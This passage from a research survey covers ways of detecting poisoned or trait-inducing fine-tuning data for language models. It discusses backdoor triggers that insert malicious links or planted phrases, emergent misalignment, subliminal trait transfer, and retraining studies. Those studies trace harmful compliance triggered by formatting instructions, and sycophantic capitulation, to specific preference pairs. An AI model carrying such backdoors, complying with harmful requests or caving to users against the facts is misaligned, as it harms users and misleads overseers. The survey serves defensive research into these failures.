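Detection in image classifiers can depend heavily on the dataset. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applied clustering to chest X-rays in which 28% of the target class was poisoned. Across five training runs with different random seeds, it found 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images and raised no false alarms. On a clean copy of CIFAR-10, however, two of the five runs flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images (up to 1,731), and the other three flagged none. The cause is unknown. This is a version of the harmless-outlier problem, and someone who trained only once could not tell whether their run was typical.

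### Screening language-model fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data for a language model usually come without labels, so the score has to be computed over the whole dataset at once. In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Choi, Du and Li (2024) tested this on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 10 to 30% were openly harmful. They centred a language model's activations and scored each pair by its squared projections onto one or more top singular vectors. Unlike the 2018 methods, theirs filters the data before any training on them.

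When 25% of the data was harmful, Llama-2-7B-chat, an early open model from Meta, had a harmful-answer rate of 39.9% after unfiltered fine-tuning. Filtering lowered the rate to 28.8%, while removing the same number of pairs at random lowered it to 37.9%, so most of the improvement came from which pairs the filter removed. But Choi and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose the cut-off and the number of singular vectors, so the method relied partly on labels to detect harm rather than some other source of variation.

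Examples with hidden triggers are harder to separate from clean ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, poisoned 10% of the data in four question-answering datasets for Llama-2-7B, so that the model would add a malicious link whenever it saw the trigger. One of the filters they tested was CUBE, an earlier method that clusters hidden-state representations. CUBE found 98 to 100% of the poisoned examples, but its F1 scores of 31 to 71% imply that only about 19 to 55% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At the low end, filtering would remove roughly half the dataset. CUBE still worked as a defence, since models trained on the remaining data never produced the link and their answers were at most five percentage points less accurate than without filtering.

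Filters based on gradients did better in this comparison. The gradient of an example is the set of weight changes that would reduce its loss fastest, so it reflects what the model would learn from that example. Clustering the gradients gave F1 scores of 94 to 100%. Zhao and colleagues' own filter, which scores each gradient separately, found all the poison in every setting, with an F1 between 70 and 99.9%. The two clustering methods averaged F1 scores of 50% or less when poison made up more than half the data. This matters for emergent misalignment, where the entire dataset is often harmful.

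*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on code models that always succeeded with a poisoning rate of only 1%. The rarer the poison, the larger the gap spectral signatures need between the representations of poisoned and clean examples. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that direct clustering became unstable at such low rates. They first set aside every response that resembled the output of a smaller reference model, then clustered the rest by the words they contained. On translation data with 1 to 5% poison, the method found at least 96% of the planted examples with a false-alarm rate of 0.0%.

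That filter uses no activations. It works because the poisoned responses repeat the same planted text, such as "Get out of my way!" at the end of a translation. The malicious link in Zhao and colleagues' datasets is also repeated text. These tests therefore provide little evidence about detecting bad medical advice, which can be harmful in a different way in every answer.

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested a case much closer to the insecure-code dataset that first produced emergent misalignment. The training data paired descriptions of programming tasks with Python code. In the poisoned pairs, vulnerable code replaced secure code that did the same job, with no trigger. Improta varied the share of poisoned pairs from zero to 20% and fine-tuned three small models, two of which wrote reasonably good code.

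Both 2018 methods were poor at finding the poisoned examples. Spectral signatures did best when 20% of the data was poisoned, with an F1 of 0.34. Half the examples it flagged were clean, and it missed three quarters of the poisoned ones. Activation clustering reached an F1 of at most 0.40. On entirely clean data, spectral signatures still flagged 10% of the examples, and one version of clustering flagged 61%. Semgrep, a program that checks code against a list of known security faults without using any model, reached an F1 of 0.70 at 20% poison.

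The models had at most a few hundred million weights, and larger ones might represent insecure code more distinctly. Improta measured how closely the models' code matched the reference solutions, but not how often it was insecure. If the models had barely learned to write insecure code, their activations may have contained little trace of it, as with the weak aeroplane backdoor.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) makes a much more optimistic claim, but about a different task. It tests whether a finished model was trained on poisoned data, not which individual examples were poisoned. The method compares hidden states on unlabelled prompts and passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder. It reportedly separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly when only 1% of the fine-tuning data were poisoned, even though harmful text did not appear until the share exceeded 7.5%. This result comes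 from a single-author preprint and needs replication.

### Outliers and named behaviours

Semgrep had an advantage over the activation methods because its rules describe what insecure code looks like. A trait direction gives activation methods a similar advantage. For example, *DataShield* (2026) computes a compliance direction as the difference between the mean activations for answers that comply with harmful requests and for refusals of them, then uses it to filter fine-tuning data that look harmless.

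The difference is greatest when every example has the same fault, as in the original insecure-code dataset. Suppose that each answer in that dataset had a projection of about 2 on a malice direction, while the model's own answers to the same requests had projections near zero. The spectral signatures method first subtracts the dataset's average, which would bring all the dataset's projections close to zero. The top singular vector would then reflect some other difference between the answers, such as their length or subject. Without that centring, the projection onto the malice direction would still be about 2 for every answer.

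A trait direction can only find behaviour that someone thought to look for. A malice direction, for example, would probably not flag a cheerful film review ending in "travelerthehorse". Clustering isolated those reviews without any description of the trigger.

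## Correlational studies: projecting training data onto trait directions

Along with their persona vectors, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a score for checking training data for a trait without a training run. The score compares the training answers with the answers the starting model would have given.

### The projection difference

Let *v* be a trait direction of length one, *x* a training prompt, *y* the training answer and *y′* the starting model's own answer to *x*. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate the score for one example as

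d = v · [h̄(x, y) − h̄(x, y′)],

where h̄ is the starting model's activation on an answer at one chosen layer, usually averaged over the answer's tokens. The score for a dataset is the mean of *d* over its examples. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the training answer has the activation (2, 3) and the model's own answer has (1, 1). The projections are 3.6 and 1.4, so the projection difference is 2.2.

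The model's own answer is the baseline because a training answer teaches a trait only to the extent that it differs from what the model would have said anyway. Raw projection, the projection of the training answer alone, omits this baseline. Two invented datasets show how this can mislead.

| Dataset | Training answer | Model's own answer | Raw projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
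| Villains' lines for a crime novel | (2, 3) | (2.4, 2.7) | 3.6 | 0 |
| Spiteful replies to customers | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Raw projection ranks the novel as more dangerous than the customer replies, even though the model would have written equally villainous lines without training and so has little malice to learn from them. The customer replies are milder but much more malicious than the model's usual replies. Kowal and colleagues warn about this problem. In their tests, raw projection sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in a set of mistaken maths solutions, while the projection difference could still find them.

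Kowal and colleagues also explain why the projection difference might work. They start from influence functions, which estimate how much a training example will change a chosen quantity, here the activation along *v*. A full estimate needs the gradient for every weight and the curvature of the loss. They leave out the curvature and assume that a change to the weights affects the activations on training and test prompts in the same way. This leaves the dot product of *v* with the gradient of the loss at one layer's activations. They replace that gradient with the gap between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer.

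That last replacement is loose. It would be exact for the logits, the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. A training step pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and pushes down every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. The push is therefore the observed token minus the model's expectation. The same relation isn't guaranteed to hold for activations halfway through the network, so only experiments can show whether the score predicts anything.

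The score takes fairly little compute. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds for raw projection, 142 for the projection difference, and 1,161 for influence functions, excluding the time to estimate the curvature. Most of the extra time over raw projection goes to generating the model's own answers. Preference data already contain a second answer to each prompt, and in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) subtract the activation on the rejected answer instead of the model's own answer.

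### How well the score predicts trait change

Later papers describe the original results only in general terms. According to Xiao and Aranguri, Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between the projections of training data onto persona vectors and the changes in behaviour after training, for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a strong correlation between changes in behaviour and how far the model's activations moved along the vector during fine-tuning. That movement can help to explain a trained model, but it can't be measured before training. Neither account gives a coefficient or compares malice, sycophancy and hallucination.

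The evidence on single examples is more mixed. Kowal and colleagues studied malice and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets in which half the examples were harmful. They ranked the examples with several methods and retrained on the selected ones. The two projection scores did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice and malicious opinions. On mistaken maths solutions, which have little in common with test questions about power or revenge, the projection difference was less reliable than the influence functions.

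Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closer to an independent replication for whole datasets. They collected wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. For one maths problem whose answer is 108, a level-one solution gave 110, and a level-five solution misread several quantities and gave 240. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each set. For maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst.

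They also projected each dataset onto eight persona vectors in the model before fine-tuning. In all four subjects, the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain) rose with the level of wrongness. Within each subject, datasets with higher projections on these traits therefore tended to produce more misalignment after fine-tuning.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The five sets in each subject used the same kinds of questions and differed mainly in how wrong the answers were, so any measure of wrongness would have ranked them well. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues already had such a measure before they computed any projections, because they had sorted the answers by GPT-4.1-mini's ratings from 1 to 10. The model's probabilities before fine-tuning also predicted how misaligned it would become. The less probable the wrong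 answers were compared with the correct ones, the more misaligned the model became, with correlations stronger than 0.8 in every subject.

Another simple baseline is to classify the training examples by reading their text. Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge each flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. A projection can add little on data like these, but it would be more useful on data that look harmless to a reader.

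### False facts that look harmless

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built such a case from 12 recent events. For each event, Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome to a false alternative. They had the model write two datasets that both asserted the false outcome.

- For the *instructed-false* dataset, a system prompt told the model to answer according to the false outcome and never admit that it was false.
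- For the *immersive-false* dataset, a system prompt described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The system prompts were removed before training, leaving only questions and answers. The instructed-false data caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

The content filters flagged very little of either version. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, and the GPT-4o judge at most 1.2%. In the projections, both versions scored higher than matched datasets of true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two versions had similar scores on all eight traits, including malice, with overlapping confidence intervals. The projections therefore distinguished false answers from true ones but didn't show which version would make the model more misaligned.

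The baseline was a set of true answers written in the same style, whereas the projection difference uses the model's own answers, so this was not quite a test of it. The facts in the two baselines would probably be similar, since the model already preferred the true outcomes, but the style would differ. Using the model's own answers might therefore have separated the two versions, but perhaps only by their wording. A classifier that only counts words could already tell the versions apart, and that was no reason to expect one to cause more misalignment than the other.

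After training, misalignment was closely correlated with how much the model still believed the true fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues estimated this belief with a truthfulness probe, a linear classifier on the model's activations. For the instructed-false models, the correlation was 0.96 with one outlier excluded. They suggest that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert things it doesn't believe. If so, the harm depends partly on whether training changes the model's beliefs, and projecting the data through the untrained model may not reveal this.

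### Training data near toxic features

In 2026, Minegishi and colleagues proposed a different forecast based on distances between the directions, usually called features, in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. These directions can't all be perpendicular (an arrangement called superposition), so strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours. For example, a training step that moves an activation by 2 along (0.6, 0.8) also raises its projection onto the neighbouring direction (0.8, 0.6) by 1.92. It doesn't change the projection onto (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the movement.

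According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), Minegishi and colleagues found that fine-tuning data are more likely to cause emergent misalignment if their features lie close to toxic ones, and they used this closeness to filter fine-tuning data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, likewise report that the closeness predicted whether misalignment emerged. Neither account gives the strength of the relation or how much misalignment the filter prevented, which makes the method hard to compare with the projection difference. In principle, it could catch some data that look harmless, since a feature for careless arithmetic might lie close to a toxic one even if no sentence in the dataset is toxic.

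Vetter and colleagues tested a related idea on human-written text. They looked for features that were more active in emergently misaligned models than in benignly fine-tuned ones, then steered with them to see which caused misalignment. Steering with the strongest feature in the open model Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then ranked one million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that caused misalignment. The top results were stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

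Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. Training did change the models' behaviour when a language model had first rewritten the same material as instruction-response pairs. A dataset can therefore strongly activate a feature that can cause misalignment without reliably teaching misalignment. Vetter and colleagues think the response format or the model-written phrasing is important.

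The result counts against scanning ordinary text for passages that activate a malicious feature and treating the activation as a measure of risk. It doesn't refute the projection difference, which needs a prompt and the model's own answer as a baseline, because a web page has neither.

### Predicting which questions get harmful answers

Activations can also help predict which questions a model will answer badly after fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* with two Qwen models of 32 billion weights each, fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. Their method has four steps.

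1. Run each test question through the model as it was before fine-tuning and record the activations at the last layer.
2. Project them onto 150 random directions and square the results.
3. Fit a Lasso model that predicts, from these 150 numbers, how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to the question will be on a scale from 0 to 100. A Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients, which sets many of them to zero.
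4. Test the predictions on questions that were not used in the fit.

They measure accuracy with

R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²,

where *s* is a question's actual score, ŝ the predicted score and s̄ the average score. A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an R² of 0. The ranges below cover two ways of reading the activations, at the prompt's last token or averaged over all of its tokens.

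| Training data | Test questions | R² from the pretrained model | R² from the chat model before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 ordinary user questions | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 questions about harmful topics | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Insecure code | 320 questions about harmful topics | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Always predicting the average gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points, and the Lasso models reduced it by 3 to 8 points. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores among the questions 200 times, no shuffled version did as well. The pretrained model predicted the scores about as well as the chat model, so the useful information doesn't seem to come from assistant training.

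These results provide little evidence about trait directions because the 150 directions were random. The Lasso may have relied mainly on each question's topic. A question about weapons is more likely to get a harmful answer than one about gardening, and comparisons with shuffled scores can't rule out this explanation. The method also needs scores from a model already fine-tuned on the dataset, so it can't be used to predict the effects of a new dataset before training.

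A second analysis by Zhang and colleagues does use the training data. They measured how much of each test question's activation lay in the 128 directions along which the training prompts varied most. The more overlap a question had, the more its later shift resembled those of the training prompts. At layer 32, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. At layer 64, it explained only 26%. The measure uses only the prompts, so it would give the same result for good and bad medical advice answering the same questions. It might help predict which questions fine-tuning will affect, but it can't show whether the effect will be harmful.

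### Traits passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is probably the hardest test for any method that scores data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) restates their main experiment. A "teacher" model with a system prompt that makes it love owls writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any output that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest. The student starts as the same model without the system prompt, and it comes to prefer owls too. The effect mostly disappears if the teacher and student start from different models.

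A person reading the number sequences could not detect the preference for owls. A projection might, because it uses the model's own activations, which may respond to patterns that mean nothing to a reader. But no study appears to have scored such sequences with the projection difference and checked whether the score predicts what the student learns.

Blank and colleagues come close to testing this. They subtracted a model's activations under a neutral system prompt from those under a prompt that gave it a favourite animal, and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering with this vector made the model better at predicting the corresponding number sequences it had written, so the numbers contain some trace of the direction. The trace seems specific to the model, because vectors from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct made number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harder to predict. A projection computed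 with a model other than the one being trained could therefore miss the trait.

They also found that, in data from a steered teacher, the gradients at the activations have a small but consistent component along the steering direction. If projections behave similarly, averaging over a large dataset might reveal a trait that no single example shows. For instance, suppose the mean projection difference were 0.03 and single examples had a standard deviation of 1. The difference would be undetectable in one sequence, but over 10,000 sequences the standard error would be 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and the mean would lie three standard errors above zero. Researchers would still need to show that ordinary number sequences don't produce a mean that large.

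Trait directions can at least predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.752 between how well each animal's vector steered the untrained model and how often the trained student named that animal. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no steering effect did not transfer. Peacocks were an exception to the pattern. Their vector steered well, but the student learned the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

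Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied which preferences a student picks up besides the intended one. They gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours and measured how much the student's probability of naming each of the 30 colours rose. They did the same for cities, animals and trees. To forecast the results, they measured how the teacher's instruction changed its activations and added 0.3 times that change to an untrained model's activations. The effects of this steering had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the actual transfer across twelve settings. A simpler forecast, which compared how two instructions changed the teacher's output probabilities, had correlations of 0.28 to 0.72 and was worse in every setting.

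These forecasts all start from the teacher's instruction. Someone who has only a file of numbers doesn't know it, and may not guess that the file has anything to do with owls. Even the right guess might be too narrow, because in about three quarters of the 900 cases that Zhao and Zhong examined, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a student whose teacher loved emerald could shift more towards green than towards emerald.

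Counting how often each number appears in the training data might work better than using activations in some cases. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), an experiment on three versions of Pythia-160M, a very small open model, replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw from the numbers that the teacher tended to write first. Students trained on these artificial sequences still acquired 40 to 92% as much of the trait as students trained on the original ones. Much of the signal in these models therefore lay in number frequencies, which a tally could measure if normal sequences were available for comparison.

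### Built datasets and ordinary data

Many of the datasets in this research were built either to contain a trait or to exclude it. Across such datasets, projection difference can correlate very strongly with the trait scores of the trained models, even if it is useless for comparing similar datasets. Suppose three harmful datasets have projection differences of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2, and the models trained on them score 62, 60 and 58 for malice. Three harmless datasets have differences of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and their models score 3, 2 and 1. The correlation over all six is 0.99, yet within each group, a higher projection difference goes with less malice. The projection difference has only separated harmful data from harmless data, which a content filter could probably do as well.

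People who fine-tune models usually need to choose between datasets that all look acceptable. The two versions of the false facts were such a case, and the projections could not rank them. Ordinary data also tend to mix a few bad examples with many good ones. If 1% of the examples had a projection difference of 4 and the rest had 0, the dataset's mean would be only 0.04. People would have to check the highest-scoring examples as well as the mean, but strong correlations across whole datasets don't show that the score ranks individual examples correctly.

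The outcome also depends on how the model is trained. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Of all sampled answers, 3.4% were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The projection difference would be identical for both runs, because it depends only on the starting model, the direction and the data. A forecast that works for LoRA may therefore give false alarms for full fine-tuning. Most of the experiments described here used LoRA.

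Human-written answers can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Data like these would test the projection difference better than datasets written to be malicious. Researchers would need to train on low-scoring datasets as well as high-scoring ones to find out how much misalignment the score fails to predict.

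## Retraining studies: removing or using the examples a direction selects

The training examples that a direction selects may resemble a behaviour without having caused it. Suppose a model has started to comply with harmful requests after training, and 3,000 of the training examples score highest on a direction for harmful compliance. The model may have learned to comply from those examples, or from thousands of others that scored lower. Researchers can test this by retraining the original model with the same settings but without the 3,000 examples. If the retrained model complies less often, those examples helped to cause the behaviour.

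The test also needs a matched control, a run trained without 3,000 randomly chosen examples. Only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to the direction.

If the rate doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose 50,000 examples all teach the same behaviour and any 10,000 of them would be enough. Removing 20,000 would then change nothing, even if the direction had selected the right examples. One way around this is to train on the selected examples alone and see whether they produce the behaviour.

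### Scoring preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri ran such a test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The developers fine-tuned it on example answers and then applied direct preference optimisation to 378,341 pairs of answers. To make the pairs, they sampled answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one.

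The method compares a change in the model's behaviour with the contrast inside each training pair. Let *p* be a test prompt, r₀ the model's answer before preference training and r₁ its answer afterwards. The behaviour-change vector is

b = h̄(p, r₁) − h̄(p, r₀),

where h̄ is again the mean activation over the tokens of an answer. For a training pair with prompt *x*, accepted answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the datapoint vector is

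q = h̄(x, y⁺) − h̄(x, y⁻).

Both vectors come from the model as it was before preference training, which processes all four answers as fixed text. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (b · q) / (‖b‖ ‖q‖).

A score near 1 means the pair rewards the kind of change the model went through, and a score near −1 means it rewards the opposite change.

Unlike the projection difference, the cosine does not depend on how far apart the two answers are. Suppose *b* points along (0.6, 0.8). A pair with q = (6, 0) has a projection of 3.6 but a cosine of only 0.6, because much of the contrast between its answers is unrelated to the behaviour. A pair with q = (0.6, 0.8) ranks higher by cosine, at 1, even though its projection is only 1.

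Computing *b* requires answers from the trained model, so the method can be used to explain a behaviour after a training run but not to predict it beforehand.

### How clustering revealed an unexpected behaviour

Without choosing a behaviour in advance, Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and random pairs from the training data, and computed the cosine for every combination of prompt and pair. They then used Ward's method to group prompts with similar rows in the resulting table, and pairs with similar columns. Ward's method starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add least to the spread within clusters when combined.

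A person then had to read each cluster and work out what its prompts had in common. One cluster contained prompts where the trained model had begun to put headings in bold, and another contained greetings that it now answered at greater length. Separate checks confirmed both changes. The number of bold markers per answer rose from about 1.1 to 6.1 during preference training, and replies to short greetings grew from about 20 to 34 tokens. The same clusters appeared in eight more random samples.

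A third, more worrying cluster contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before preference training and now obeyed. In the matching training pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request that the rejected answer refused. GPT-4o had apparently graded some answers higher for following instructions that the model should have declined.

Xiao and Aranguri call the resulting behaviour distractor-triggered compliance. The model refuses a harmful request when it appears alone but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. They measured this using 100 answers to each of 120 real user prompts of this form. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as harmful. Before preference training, the harmful rate was close to zero with or without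 the formatting instruction. After training, it rose to 7.63% with the instruction and was still low without it. The larger OLMo 2 32B reached 25%.

Some of the published examples are mild. In one test prompt, the user asks for something harmful to shout at their parents. In one of the suspect training pairs, the preferred response is a mock-medieval insult and the rejected response is a refusal. The behaviour still matters because ordinary safety tests, which use harmful requests without formatting instructions, would miss it.

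To trace the behaviour's cause, Xiao and Aranguri needed a less noisy direction than a single prompt could give. They had another model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 that drew harmful answers only when preference training was combined with a formatting instruction. They then averaged the behaviour-change vectors for these 150 prompts at layer 20. Adding this average, at a strength of 2, to the model from before preference training raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 29% on prompts with formatting instructions. It had little effect on the same requests without those instructions, so the direction was fairly specific to the behaviour.

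### Results of filtering and swapping

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by their cosine with this direction and repeated the whole of preference training with the top pairs changed. In some runs they filtered the pairs out. In others they swapped the labels, so that the accepted answer became the rejected one. They compared the direction with three other ways of choosing pairs:

- a random choice
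- LESS, a gradient method that looks for pairs whose effect on the weights resembles that of 150 examples of the behaviour
- a judge model that rates how much more toxic the accepted answer is than the rejected one

The table gives the harmful rate after retraining, compared with 7.63% for the original data.

| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 filtered | 12,000 filtered | 30,000 filtered | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
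|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Gradient method | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Judge model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |
| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |

The direction selected pairs that cause the behaviour. Filtering out its top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, lowered the harmful rate to 2.86%, while filtering out 30,000 random pairs left it at 6.67%. Swapping the top 30,000 pairs instead of filtering them out gave 1.66%, the lowest rate in the table.

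However, part of the improvement from swapping doesn't depend on the direction, since swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96%. A swapped pair teaches the opposite of what it taught before, so it also cancels some of the effect of similar pairs. If these effects simply added up, swapping 8% of the pairs at random would weaken everything the model learned from preference training by about 16%.

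This damage shows up in other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 72.5% to 68.2% when Xiao and Aranguri swapped the direction's top 30,000 pairs, and to 68.5% when they swapped random ones. Swapping the top pairs also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 6.8% to 11.2%, and swapping random pairs had nearly the same effect. Filtering left maths accuracy nearly unchanged, at 72.9%.

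It is less clear that the direction chooses pairs better than the alternatives do. When 3,000 pairs were filtered out, both the gradient method and the judge did better than the direction. The judge's 3.48% is close to the direction's best filtering result, and the judge removed a tenth as many pairs. The reported error margins reflect differences between test prompts, not between training runs. The three runs with random filtering ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, so a gap of half a percentage point between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

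Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become a noisy way to choose examples when the selection is large, whereas activation similarity remains meaningful. The filtering results fit this explanation, but the swapping results don't, because the gradient method's rate was as low with 30,000 swapped pairs as with 12,000.

The direction's clearest advantage is its low cost. Ranking all 378,341 pairs took an estimated $30 of computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude retraining, the cost of which led Xiao and Aranguri to test only one behaviour. They also retrained only one model. Their clustering showed that preference training had raised OLMo 3 7B's rate of harmful answers to certain role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%, but they didn't retrain that model to confirm the cause.

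### Removing whole source models

Each accepted answer came from one of 20 known models, so the ranking can also show which models supplied the most suspect pairs. Of the InternLM-2.5-20B answers that GPT-4o had graded highest, 1.87% were among the direction's top 3,000, compared with 0.8% for the average model. Removing every pair with an answer from any of the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to 2.33%.

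A variant of the ranking scores each pair by its highest cosine with any of the 150 separate vectors, instead of its cosine with their average. It picked three of the same four models, but chose GPT-4o instead of the smaller Gemma model. Removing these four lowered the rate further, to 1.17%, and maths accuracy was 74.2%.

This is the lowest harmful rate in the study, but it came from removing much more data. The four models had written 92,622 of the accepted answers, so Xiao and Aranguri removed at least a quarter of the data. They report no comparison with removing four randomly chosen source models. Removing the four models selected by the judge's ranking gave a rate of 3.03%, although those models had written only about a third as many accepted answers. The variant had also done worse than the average direction when used to select individual pairs, with a rate of 4.52% after filtering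 30,000. Its better result with source models may therefore be partly due to chance.

### Sycophancy spread across a whole dataset

The same method failed on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions and followed each answer with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagrees. OLMo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

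They built a direction for this change, ranked the preference pairs by their cosine similarity to it, and retrained the model without the highest-ranked pairs. Even after they removed 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the model was about as sycophantic as before.

One possible reason is that they built the direction using the trained model's activations on the new answers instead of the original model's. When Xiao and Aranguri tried this, they got a weaker direction, and steering with it raised the harmful rate to only 19% instead of 29%. But the rest of the evidence suggests that better activations wouldn't have helped much, because no small group of pairs was responsible.

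In nearly half the dataset, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one in the same test. The pairs contain almost no sycophancy, though. Only 11 of them involve a user correcting a fact, and a judge found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of accepted answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. Yet training on this part alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing all its labels produced a rate of 0.6%. The trained model seems to have picked up sycophancy while learning many small differences between the two models' answers.

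Blank and colleagues also trained on random samples of this part of the data, and about 75,000 pairs were enough to reach the full level of sycophancy. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves far more than 75,000, so filtering would fail unless the removed pairs contained nearly all the sycophantic influence.

Selecting pairs to train on avoids this problem. Blank and colleagues selected pairs with a method that doesn't use activations. It scores each pair by how much more an instruction to be sycophantic raises the probability of the accepted answer than that of the rejected one. With OLMo 3's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made the model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did.

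Testing the models that write the data was much more informative. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of writers and compared each student's sycophancy with

ln(s_C / s_R).

Here s_C is how often the writer of the accepted answers gave in to a challenge, and s_R is how often the writer of the rejected answers did. This logarithm explained 76% of the variation between students. It is 3.1 for the two Qwen models and would be zero if both writers were equally sycophantic. Someone choosing models to write preference data could therefore test them for sycophancy first, without scoring any pairs.

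In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a purely correlational study, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) projected the training data of OLMo 3 and two other open model families onto sycophancy directions. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. They conclude that models may be exposed to the most sycophancy at that earlier stage. Their version of the test used longer and increasingly forceful rebuttals to answers about maths and medicine. OLMo 3 7B already gave in 60.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and 63.8% after preference training.

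The two studies measure different kinds of pressure, so their rates aren't directly comparable, and both stages may contribute to sycophancy. But the reversed labels show that the preference data do cause it. Yang and colleagues say that a high projection suggests a cause but doesn't prove one.

### Training only on the selected examples

Kowal and colleagues tried both removing the highest-scoring examples from their half-harmful datasets and training on those examples alone. Removing them lowered the trait scores substantially. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model more malicious than training on everything. For insecure code, training on the full mixture gave a malice score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset gave a score roughly ten times as high. A dataset that appears harmless overall can therefore contain a harmful minority whose effect the other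 examples dilute.

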